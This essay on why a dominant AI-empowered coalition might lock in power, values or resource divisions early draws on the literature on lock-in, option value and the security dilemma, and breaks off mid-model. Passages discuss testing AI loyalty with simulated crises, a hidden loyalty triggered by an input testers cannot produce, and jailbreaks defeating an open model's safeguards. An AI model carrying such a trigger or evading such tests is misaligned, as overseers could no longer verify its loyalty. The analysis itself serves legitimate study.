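# Security pressures that push a dominant AI actor toward irreversible early choices

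## What would a dominant AI actor be keeping open?

A dominant AI actor is a state, company or coalition that, together with its AI systems, is too powerful for any other party to oppose successfully. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed this possibility since the early 2000s. Much of the discussion concerns tyrants, or AI systems that escape their makers' control. An actor with good intentions and obedient AI systems would face a separate problem. It might prefer to leave the deepest questions about the future open until people have had time to think about them. But it would also have rivals, or suspect that it did, and the steps it took against them might settle some of those questions anyway.

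Suppose a coalition of states and companies builds superintelligent AI before anyone else and can no longer lose a contest with any other party. Its AI is aligned, which here means only that the AI does what the coalition intends. The members mean well but disagree about a good deal. They announce that for a hundred years they will make no permanent decisions about the future of humanity, such as adopting a final world constitution, dividing up the stars, or settling whether artificial minds have rights. In the meantime, people everywhere will think and argue about these questions with the AI's help. Judging whether the coalition could keep that promise requires knowing what would count as breaking it, and accounts in the literature differ on this.

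### The coalition's position

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work that people can do. The philosopher William MacAskill describes superintelligence as AI far more capable than the best humans in all domains, in *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The usual term for what a lead in such technology might bring is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) has a stricter test, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A coalition that could win any war, but couldn't counter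 a beaten enemy who releases an engineered virus, would probably pass Bostrom's test but would fail the stricter one.

No state, company or coalition holds such an advantage in late 2026. Researchers dispute how long a lead in AI lasts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that any leader will pull so far ahead: capabilities may grow without a single decisive jump, and well-resourced rivals may steal the leading model.

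An actor that did get there could try to form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine, so it need not be tyrannical. It could contain many different independent people and groups, elect its leaders, and enforce only a few background conditions that most inhabitants never notice, which would leave room for a century of open argument.

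On the day of its victory, though, the coalition is not yet a singleton. It can defeat anyone it can find, but it may not be able to prevent every threat, because someone may have hidden a weapon or copied a model, or a general may be loyal to somebody else. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton, on Bostrom's account, while independent space colonies were within reach. To become one, the coalition has to remove these dangers, and much the same tools could then make it permanent. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last for ever if surveillance and related technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging.

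### Safety, then reflection, then action

The coalition's plan comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets out a three-step strategy for humanity. Humanity should first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of losing its long-term potential is low and stays low. It should then take its time to work out which future would be best, a period Ord calls the long reflection. Only after that should it act on the answer. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord compared this order to dealing with a burning house, where one would put out the fires, fit alarms and sprinklers, decide what to do with one's resources, and then do it. The reason for waiting is that humanity may be unable to revise what it does with the universe.

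Ord's arithmetic shows why "low and stays low" is a demanding condition. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the one before (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 90.5%. The forum post *What is existential security*, which works through this part of Ord's book, adds that a constant risk would also meet the condition if it were tiny enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

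Ideally, the reflection should produce the true answer to which future is best, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, Ord would accept the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection, or, failing that too, the best available way to reconcile the remaining views. MacAskill describes the same period as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life. In *Viatopia* he treats it as one of several proposals for a good waystation, a state of society from which people can still steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what it is.

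Estimates of how long the reflection should last differ widely, which matters because a shorter one would be easier to protect. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years, and rejects them all. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending the idea, discusses a much shorter period because AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than unaided people could in a thousand. The coalition's hundred years falls between the older proposals and the newer one.

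Safety and reflection can conflict. For Ord, safety means both getting out of immediate danger and building lasting safeguards that make humanity almost impossible to destroy. Somebody has to design those safeguards before the reflection has reached any conclusion, using whatever opinions they hold at the time. MacAskill's provisional list of what a waystation needs contains the same tension, since he wants to preserve a wide variety of possible futures and also wants structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The two aims are compatible in small cases, as when a city sets up a permanent fire brigade without deciding what to build. They are harder to reconcile when the permanent structure is an AI-run police force for the whole planet.

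Ord is also writing about the safety of humanity, which is different from the safety of the coalition. If the coalition fell, a successor might protect humanity's reflection just as well, in which case humanity would lose very little. The coalition will be tempted to equate the two because it can't protect anybody's reflection once it loses power.

### The questions at stake

Some of the questions are about which beings matter morally. If people had been able to settle other planets a few hundred years ago, they might well have taken slavery with them, and *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that people today would take factory farming. Digital minds raise the same question in a new form, because copying a program a billion times is morally significant if the program can suffer but only adds equipment if it can't.

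Other open questions concern what makes a life good. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain, while desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. The two theories mostly give the same advice in ordinary life, but they would differ for an actor with the resources of a galaxy, which could fill it either with minds in constant bliss or with minds that get everything they want. *For A Deep Reflection* claims that acting on the wrong theory would forfeit nearly all the value available. That seems too strong as a general rule, because it assumes that the best future on one theory is almost worthless on the other, but it is plausible for any actor that pursues one theory as far as possible.

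Theories of population ethics disagree about how many beings should exist. Totalism, one of the leading theories, values a population by adding up everyone's welfare: V = Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the welfare of person i. Critical-level theories first subtract a threshold c from each person's welfare, so that V = Σ (wᵢ − c), and a life below the threshold makes the world worse even if the person living it is glad to be alive. Under totalism, ten billion people at welfare 10 have a total value of 100 billion and a trillion people at welfare 0.5 have a total value of 500 billion, so a totalist prefers the larger population. Under a critical-level theory with a threshold of 1, the smaller population scores 90 billion and the larger one scores minus 500 billion, which is worse than an empty universe's score of zero.

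Another open question is who may decide all this. Ord conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that real public debate falls far short of what a long reflection would need, and that people might fight over it once they saw that someone could implement the result. The coalition can decline to rule on population ethics for a hundred years, but it can't fully defer the question of who decides, because somebody has to govern in the meantime and the coalition has already given a provisional answer by governing.

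### When a question has closed

Writers in this field use "lock-in" for the moment when questions like these stop being open, but define it in at least two ways. Ord calls something locked in when it has become almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the term by uncertainty in *AGI and Lock-in*. As MacAskill reports their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any serious probability afterward.

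An event can cause lock-in under this definition without settling the outcome. If twenty possible forms of world government each had a 5% chance of prevailing, an event that left two of them with 49% each would lock in a good deal, even though nobody could yet tell which would prevail. A society could also alternate between boom and bust forever and still meet the definition, provided that an observer could predict the cycle. Other definitions require more stability. The post *What is lock in* collects several, including an earlier one by Riedel, under which values are locked in when an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time.

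The choice of definition usually makes no difference, but it does in the following case. Suppose the coalition appoints a chair with full legal authority to reopen any question, and the AI would carry out the chair's order the same afternoon. But the chair is content and, because of advances in medicine, will not die of old age. The advisers all share the chair's opinions, and no opponent can press an argument. Every competent forecaster agrees that the chair will never change course.

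Nothing is locked in on Ord's definition, because change would be easy. Ord said something close to this in the podcast interview. If humanity stays on a bad path for millions of years, always able to turn back but never doing so, he thinks it has failed to achieve its potential. He would not classify that as an existential catastrophe, which requires a fairly sharp moment of loss. On Finnveden et al.'s definition, however, the outcome was locked in as soon as the chair's constancy became predictable. MacAskill agrees with them, and thinks rulers who could change their views but won't are some of the central cases the concept should cover.

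The uncertainty-based definition is the safer guide for the coalition because it requires judging how likely anyone is to reverse a measure, which is harder than judging whether they could. If the coalition asked only whether its measures were reversible, it could approve almost anything. The surveillance network has an off switch and the AI will obey a repeal, so both would pass that test every year, even if they were still in place unchanged after a hundred years.

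That definition has defects too. MacAskill admits that no clear line separates "notable" uncertainty from the ordinary kind. The definition also counts success as lock-in, because if the century of argument went well and nearly everyone came to agree, uncertainty about the future would collapse just as it does under the contented chair. So the coalition cannot sensibly aim to avoid lock-in forever. It wants to avoid a collapse of uncertainty caused by something other than the reflection, and the most likely such cause is its own fear.

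### Four things that can be fixed

Lock-in is always the lock-in of some particular feature, and for a dominant actor four features deserve separate names:

- Who holds power. The coalition makes itself, or its successors by its own choice, impossible to remove.
- What values guide that power. The coalition commits itself, or its AI, to one view of what is good.
- Who owns resources. The coalition gives out land, computing power or star systems in a way that later generations cannot realistically undo.
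- The procedure for deciding. The coalition fixes who votes, who has a veto, and what may come to a vote at all.

An actor can fix any one of these and leave another open. If a coalition irrevocably handed its power to an elected world assembly, nobody could predict what the assembly would do with the galaxy. MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might later cede power or reflect at length. He thinks this unlikely, since moral progress has often needed opponents whom a ruler cannot ignore, and a dictator can ignore everyone. He also thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether a regime does, and he counts any procedure that values include for revising themselves as part of those values. A coalition whose one fixed commitment was to follow the better argument could still revise its other views, unlike a coalition that had fixed a creed.

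The distribution of resources is easy to overlook because it looks like administration. If holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering one, the first distribution could last indefinitely, apart from gifts and trade. MacAskill considers three ways to make it. Under "finders keepers", the systems go to whoever is strongest when settlement begins, and under an auction they go to whoever is richest. A principled scheme would avoid both results but could rest on a mistaken principle. In all three cases, who receives the systems will largely determine what the galaxy is used for, even if no one decides that question directly.

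A procedural rule can have a similar effect. Suppose the coalition protects its century of deliberation by requiring every founding member to consent to any permanent decision. When the hundred years are up, the rule also gives each founder a veto over whatever the rest of humanity has concluded, including that the founders should step down. The founders would have adopted this seemingly cautious rule for security, so that no faction could seize the outcome while the others were still deliberating.

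## Who could still threaten an actor that is already dominant?

The founders' veto makes sense only if some faction could seize control of the outcome, so the coalition needs to know who could still threaten it. The possible threats are rivals who catch up, weapons and AI models that survive the coalition's victory, defectors in its own ranks, groups that leave for space, and alien civilisations.

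### The argument that suppression is cheap

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a dominant institution could hold off every human threat with resources it could easily spare. They assume the institution has uncontested military and economic power, an unlimited supply of reliably loyal AI agents, and a determination to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. Loyal AI systems would run the army, the power stations and the administration, so nobody could bring the institution down by striking or refusing orders. An opponent would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could have enough AI watchers to notice.

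In the most extreme version, every person has a personal AI watcher at least as good as a human guard. In 2022, $10 an hour rented eight graphics processors that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. The argument therefore depends on computing becoming cheaper. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the cost to about 7% of present world output, and would take about 26 years at the slow end of that range and 8 at the fast end. AI could shorten the wait by speeding up technology and making the world richer, but a newly victorious coalition would probably not have this system immediately.

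A dominant institution might not need complete control to stay in power. On one speculative estimate, it would at minimum have to keep others from acquiring weapons or armies that could challenge it, and from escaping to parts of space it doesn't govern. It might also have to suppress some ideas, for instance if certain arguments could corrupt its AI systems. Otherwise people could say what they liked, and could perhaps even change the system by voting. The main doubt about this estimate concerns cybersecurity, because a hack that a decentralised world would survive might be a catastrophe where one institution runs everything.

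All of this describes what an institution could do once it is uncontested. Most of the sceptics discussed below doubt that AI would lead straight to that position, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. After winning, the coalition still has to get through a period in which others can contest its position.

### Rivals catching up

A rival can catch up by doing its own research, copying published methods or stealing a model. The best current evidence on how fast this happens comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

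Other estimates are mostly longer, and they vary with the test. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). Its October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months, though Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, which suggests that public scores overstate the open models' abilities. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the longest estimate, six to eighteen months.

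These figures may understate the lead that a secretive coalition would have. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a coalition that published nothing would be harder to copy than a company that sells access to its best system. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching superintelligence a week before anyone else would not by itself bring supremacy, because the gap in capability is what matters. A six-month lead might be a small gap in capability at the 2026 pace but an enormous one if AI were doing all the research. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects current methods to reach strong superintelligence over months or years, with several projects advancing together, which makes a decisive lead less likely. A thief would also need computers to run a stolen model. According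 to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Does a lead of some months then grow or fade? Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates a leading and a following economy that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Each gap grows or shrinks by itself, and the gaps also feed one another, since better AI gets more use and use produces experience that improves it. Let λₓ and λ_z be the rates at which the technology gap and the deployment gap change on their own, with negative numbers for gaps that shrink. Let β be the strength with which deployment improves technology, and ρ the strength of the reverse effect. When both gaps shrink on their own and hardware is plentiful,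 the lead nevertheless grows if

βρ > λₓλ_z.

With both rates at −0.25 and weak feedbacks of 0.05 and 0.1, the product of the feedbacks (0.005) is smaller than the product of the rates (0.0625), so the follower catches up. With both rates at −0.2 and both feedbacks at 0.9, the product of the feedbacks (0.81) is larger than the product of the rates (0.04), so the leader pulls away. If AI improves itself strongly enough to make λₓ positive, the lead always grows in this model.

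Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which one economy had a head start of 3 to 24 months over another. The two converged in about a fifth of the runs. After twenty years, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital could move. In the rest, the leader pulled ahead slowly and was on average about 30% richer by then. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap.

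Those shares reflect Sytsma's choice to draw λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so they are not probabilities. That choice built self-improving AI into more than 60% of the runs, which therefore could not converge. Somewhat over half of the others did. The simulations suggest that an early lead probably lasts if AI keeps speeding up its own improvement, and otherwise may or may not last. Even with self-improving AI, the leader took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. Unless the coalition shuts down its rivals' AI programmes, which it has the power to do, it would spend much of that decade next to economies that could still hurt it.

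### Weapons and models that survive the victory

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a threat that can remain after a rival is defeated. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026) is an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with two analysts associated with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Winter-Levy observed that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough. Russia could absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop the missiles.

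Submarines make it very hard to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works through seawater, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might find them by combining sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface. The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Missile launchers on trucks are easier to find, because AI is good at picking out patterns in satellite images, but their owners can hide them in tunnels, build decoys or drive them faster.

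Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the geopolitical stakes. For example, if a rival has ten missile submarines and an attack on each has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives with as many as 200 warheads. For a 99% chance of sinking all ten, each attack would need a 99.9% chance of success. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, and failures might not be independent, since one unnoticed countermeasure could save the whole fleet.

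Delaney similarly thinks that even speculative methods of disarming a rival, such as tiny drones that jam launch mechanisms, could leave dozens of working warheads. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) also argues that rational leaders would almost never attempt a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. That could change. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy grants that very fast AI progress could create such periods again, since a rival might not learn of a breakthrough in time to adapt.

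Even a coalition that "can no longer lose" a war, then, may lose several cities while winning one. A submarine whose government has surrendered should remain a danger for months rather than decades, because it needs food, repairs and a port. A warhead in a cave could remain a danger for longer. Unless missile defences become nearly perfect, both threats will most likely end with the owners handing over the weapons, which requires them to trust the coalition to keep its promises afterwards.

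Copied AI models are harder still to account for. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks unaided. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late September the Chinese company Zhipu had published an open-weight model that was also strong at building such attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Epoch AI used the same model to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per version.

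Nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. The Decoder reported that AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The danger should still shrink as defenders use similar or better models to repair the software the model could attack. Old cyber tools would therefore stop being a concern sooner than a model that can help design weapons.

A copied model also needs chips, and someone might have hidden those too. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the world's total kept that pace, a secret store with 1% of it would have only about 0.06% three years later. Its owners would soon be unable to race the coalition. But better algorithms would get more out of the same chips, and a group that wants to build one terrible weapon doesn't need a large share of the world's computing capacity. So inspectors would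 have to trace old chips through sales records and electricity use until the hardware wore out.

The argument that a dominant actor could easily suppress threats is weaker for engineered pathogens. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set natural pandemics aside mainly because AI systems don't catch diseases and an AI civilisation wouldn't need people. The same reasoning would cover an engineered plague, but it doesn't help a coalition that wants living people to spend a century thinking. Pimpale notes that biological weapons need a laboratory, whereas cyberweapons need only a computer, so inspectors have something to monitor. The knowledge of how to make a pathogen could last indefinitely, but the threat would end once detection, vaccines and protective equipment could contain any outbreak. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts extremely effective defences against pandemics. It adds that any civilisation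 that wanted to survive would have to control weapons of mass destruction, whether or not anyone was dominant. Some of the coalition's surveillance would therefore protect humanity as well as the coalition.

### Defectors

Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee could take over the world after controlling a superintelligence for a few hours, or whether a military coup could do it in a few days. Nobody knows, but a handful of people who can give orders to an obedient AI don't need thousands of soldiers and officials to go along with their plot. A member of the coalition might also have arranged for some of the systems to obey someone else. The human side of this threat would end if no small group could issue an important order without others seeing and approving it.

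*AGI and Lock-in* proposes testing the loyalty of AI systems by putting copies of each system through simulated crises that it can't tell from real ones. But some situations can't be simulated. Anyone can quickly check that two large prime numbers multiply to a given product, but if the product is large enough, nobody can work out the primes from the product alone. A system that would change sides on seeing the right pair of primes could pass every test, because the testers couldn't produce them. The paper suggests supervising a system closely whenever it meets such an input, and reading its internal computations directly. It considers it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay enough could build AI transparent enough for this.

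A concealed loyalty in an AI system could last much longer than a human conspiracy, whose members grow old, quarrel and confess. This is because the error correction that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends for keeping an institution's values intact would preserve a hidden instruction just as well. The loyalty would end only when inspectors found it or the coalition replaced the system with one whose whole history it could vouch for. In its first year, though, the coalition is likely to rely on systems it built in a hurry, before it had won.

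### Departures and aliens

A group that left Earth and settled beyond the coalition's reach could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. This danger begins when independent settlement becomes possible, though it could take a long time to develop. *AGI and Lock-in* treats unauthorised space travel as one of the few things a dominant institution must prevent, at least until it controls all reachable resources in space. That policy would be hard to reconcile with a coalition's wish to leave the division of space undecided.

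Aliens are the one group that a dominant institution might be unable to suppress, because they might be stronger than humanity when the two first meet. The outcome would depend on whether occupied territory is easier to defend than to conquer. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on models in which humanity will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. The danger would end, at the latest, about 150 billion years from now, when the expansion of space will have cut each small cluster of galaxies off from the rest.

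### Degrees of dominance, and when the danger peaks

Delaney separates a decisive advantage, which makes an actor almost certain to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing. The coalition probably has only a decisive advantage on the day of its victory. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political control. Weisiger points to Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had ample military power but failed to establish the kind of government it wanted, and Winter-Levy makes the same point about Vietnam and the Taliban. The coalition would have an easier task than those armies because it would have AI police and administrators, and because preventing attacks is less ambitious than rebuilding a country. But it would still depend on local people to tell it where things are hidden, and Weisiger expects suspicion of AI propaganda to harden resistance.

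The gap between the two kinds of advantage is likely to be widest at the start, when rivals are only months behind, submarines are at sea, nobody has finished inspecting the AI systems, and much of the surveillance network doesn't exist yet. Winter-Levy notes that states seldom absorb a new technology as fast as it arrives, because they have to test it and rewrite their military doctrine. The coalition's enemies would also have reason to act quickly. In Sytsma's simulations with self-improving AI, the strongest package of measures to hold back the leader prevented hundredfold dominance about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, but only 12% of the time once the leader was five times richer. For most of the threats here, the first few years look more dangerous than the following ninety, though the danger could peak later if weapons of mass destruction became much easier to make, or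 if settlers left for space and returned powerful.

The coalition may not feel any safer as those years pass, because it can't see the threats that remain. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has hidden a warhead, and it runs a search that would find one 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 2%. But if its analysts believe a competent enemy would have chosen a hiding place where the search had only a 10% chance of success, the probability falls only to about 9%, and repeating the search won't help much if it keeps missing the same places. Lalwani doubted that a president would fully trust an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and the same doubt would apply to a report that no weapons were left.

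## When is it rational to commit early instead of waiting?

Waiting a century is risky because the coalition can't be sure that every warhead and copied model is gone. Waiting also has a benefit, since the coalition should know more by the end of the century. Economists have a standard way of valuing that benefit, and political scientists have studied why states that would rather wait sometimes act immediately.

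### What waiting is worth

When people can postpone a decision but can't undo it, being able to wait for better information has its own value, which economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to wild land that an owner could preserve or develop. Because development is permanent, the owner can keep both options open only by preserving the land.

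The same reasoning applies to a permanent scheme for dividing up the stars. Suppose the scheme has an even chance of being worth 10 and an even chance of being worth −6, that leaving the stars undivided is worth 0, and that some years of debate would reveal which is the case. The scheme is worth 2 on average, so adopting it now looks better than never adopting it. But a coalition that waits will adopt it only if it turns out well, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The option value is the difference, 3. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

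option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}.

B₂(1) is the later benefit if the question has been settled, B₂(0) is the later benefit if it has been left open, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The result is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as choosing before. In the example, adopting the scheme at once would be right only if it brought more than 3 in extra benefits during the years of debate.

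The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment, and Fisher shows that the two are formally equivalent. Even when an irreversible step is worth taking, it can be a mistake to take it now. Suppose a factory costs 90 and produces one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for 10 now, the price will move next year to either 15 or 5 with equal probability and stay there, and the interest rate is 10%. Building today gives an expected profit of 20. Waiting a year, and building only if the price goes up, is worth about 34 in today's money, even though the firm loses a year's sales. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel found that under ordinary conditions it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

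Fisher stresses that waiting is valuable only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If the coalition spent its century under a contented chair whom nobody could contradict, it would learn very little, and it would gain almost nothing by surviving to the end.

### Rivals who might move first

An owner of wild land can wait because nobody else is allowed to build on it, but firms seldom have that protection. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes an extreme case in which two identical firms could make the same investment and the first to do so takes everything. Each wants to move just before the other, so one of them invests as soon as it is barely profitable, and the value of waiting disappears. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, prove that, with two competitors,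 the threat of pre-emption makes the leader move so early that it ends up no better off than the follower.

Weeds also studies a less extreme case, a patent race in which a firm that has begun research has a fixed chance of success in each period. The rival's chance of success lowers the value of both investing second and keeping the option open. It discounts whatever the waiting firm hopes to gain, much as a higher interest rate would. A 1% yearly chance of losing control would have a similar effect on the coalition's plans.

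Competition can also delay commitment. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if moving first brings only a small gain, both sides may adopt late. In some of Weeds's cases, each firm holds back for fear of starting the race, and both wait longer than a firm with no competitors would. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, found that firms also delay too long when the second to enter can benefit from what the first has done.

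The coalition may benefit from being the first to claim a star system, but there is no obvious advantage in being the first to adopt a theory of population ethics, and by waiting it could learn from others' mistakes. It would have a reason to hurry over population ethics only if someone else might seize the power to impose a different answer.

### The security dilemma

The coalition can try to reduce that danger by arming, inspecting and watching. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

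Jervis thinks that even an actor that can't lose a war would not escape the security dilemma, because a state that is safe through superior power can use that safety to exploit others, and they will arm in response. The coalition's neighbours can't verify that it means well, much less that its leaders will in fifty years. Some neighbours will want to keep a few warheads hidden as insurance, and the coalition's precautions would then have increased the dangers it faces.

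Well-meaning actors are also prone to assume that only aggressors have reason to fear them. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty threatened only countries planning aggression, and agreed when a senator compared it to a law against burglary. Jervis points out that anyone who believes this will treat an objection as evidence of guilt. The coalition could easily reason the same way about a government that refused its inspectors.

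The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. Jervis argues that when states can be safe only by expanding, even those content with what they have must behave like aggressors. In 1799, for example, the French government mainly wanted to keep the Revolution's gains but believed that only an offensive could protect them. When defence has the advantage, states can protect themselves without alarming their neighbours much, and they can safely wait for clear evidence of a threat.

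Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) dispute part of this view in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states still do best when defence has a strong advantage, but they do worst when the balance between offence and defence is intermediate, and better again when attack is very easy.

Leaders can also misjudge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that would favour whoever attacked first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks leaders who had known this would have negotiated much more seriously. The coalition's belief that it must act before its enemies do could be wrong in the same way.

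### Power that is about to shift

Commitment problems can also make it rational to act early. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One of his answers is that the parties would gain from a deal but can't trust each other to keep it. His example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot dead can't retaliate.

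The problem is worst when power is about to shift. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for two patient states. Let d be the fraction of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the coming rise in the stronger-growing state's chance of winning. The declining state will attack now if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the declining state attacks when the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 60% would still allow a deal, but a rise to 70% would not. If war would destroy half of them, no shift is large enough, which helps explain why nuclear weapons discourage preventive attacks.

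The rising state would like to secure peace by promising to be generous later. But once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise, and the declining state knows this. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and Fearon emphasises that it need not expect an attack. The problem can arise even when both sides understand each other perfectly and neither is greedy. The declining state is therefore under pressure to act while a shift in power is expected but incomplete. If nobody expects a shift, nobody gains by hurrying, and once the shift is over, the declining state has lost its chance.

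This applies to the coalition twice, first while it is still building its superintelligent AI and its rivals are the ones in decline. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states which expect such a system to bring a decisive military advantage would have reason to attack the data centres before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to keep the war limited. The coalition could promise its rivals a century of open reflection, but nobody could enforce that promise after the coalition had won.

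After its victory, the coalition may itself expect to decline, because its lead could shrink or its members could fall out. Powell's argument applies not only to war but to any inefficient step a party takes to secure its share while it can, such as staging a coup or shielding a policy from future opponents. A coalition worried about its position in twenty years might therefore write its values into a constitution that nobody can amend, or choose its own successors, without attacking anyone. A faction inside the coalition could do the same to the other members.

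Powell describes another reason to act, which applies even without a shift in power. Guarding against a threat forever can cost more than removing it, as President Eisenhower worried in 1953 when he considered the price of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. A coalition facing a hundred years of patrols and inspections could likewise conclude that removing the threat would cost less.

These pressures do not make early action inevitable. Fearon doubts that the fear of decline has often caused a war by itself, and he notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Katzke and Futerman think states considering a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If racing alone is worth 2 and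 holding back alone is worth nothing, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. This low threshold depends on their judgement that even the winner of a race would gain very little.

### A worked example

The following model puts option value and danger together. It is an illustration constructed for the coalition's case, with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature. Let h be the hazard rate, meaning the yearly probability that the coalition loses control while it waits, and let T be the number of years it waits. Its chance of still being in control at the end is

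s = (1 − h)^T.

Waiting is better than committing now if

s × V(reflected) + (1 − s) × V(lost) > V(now).

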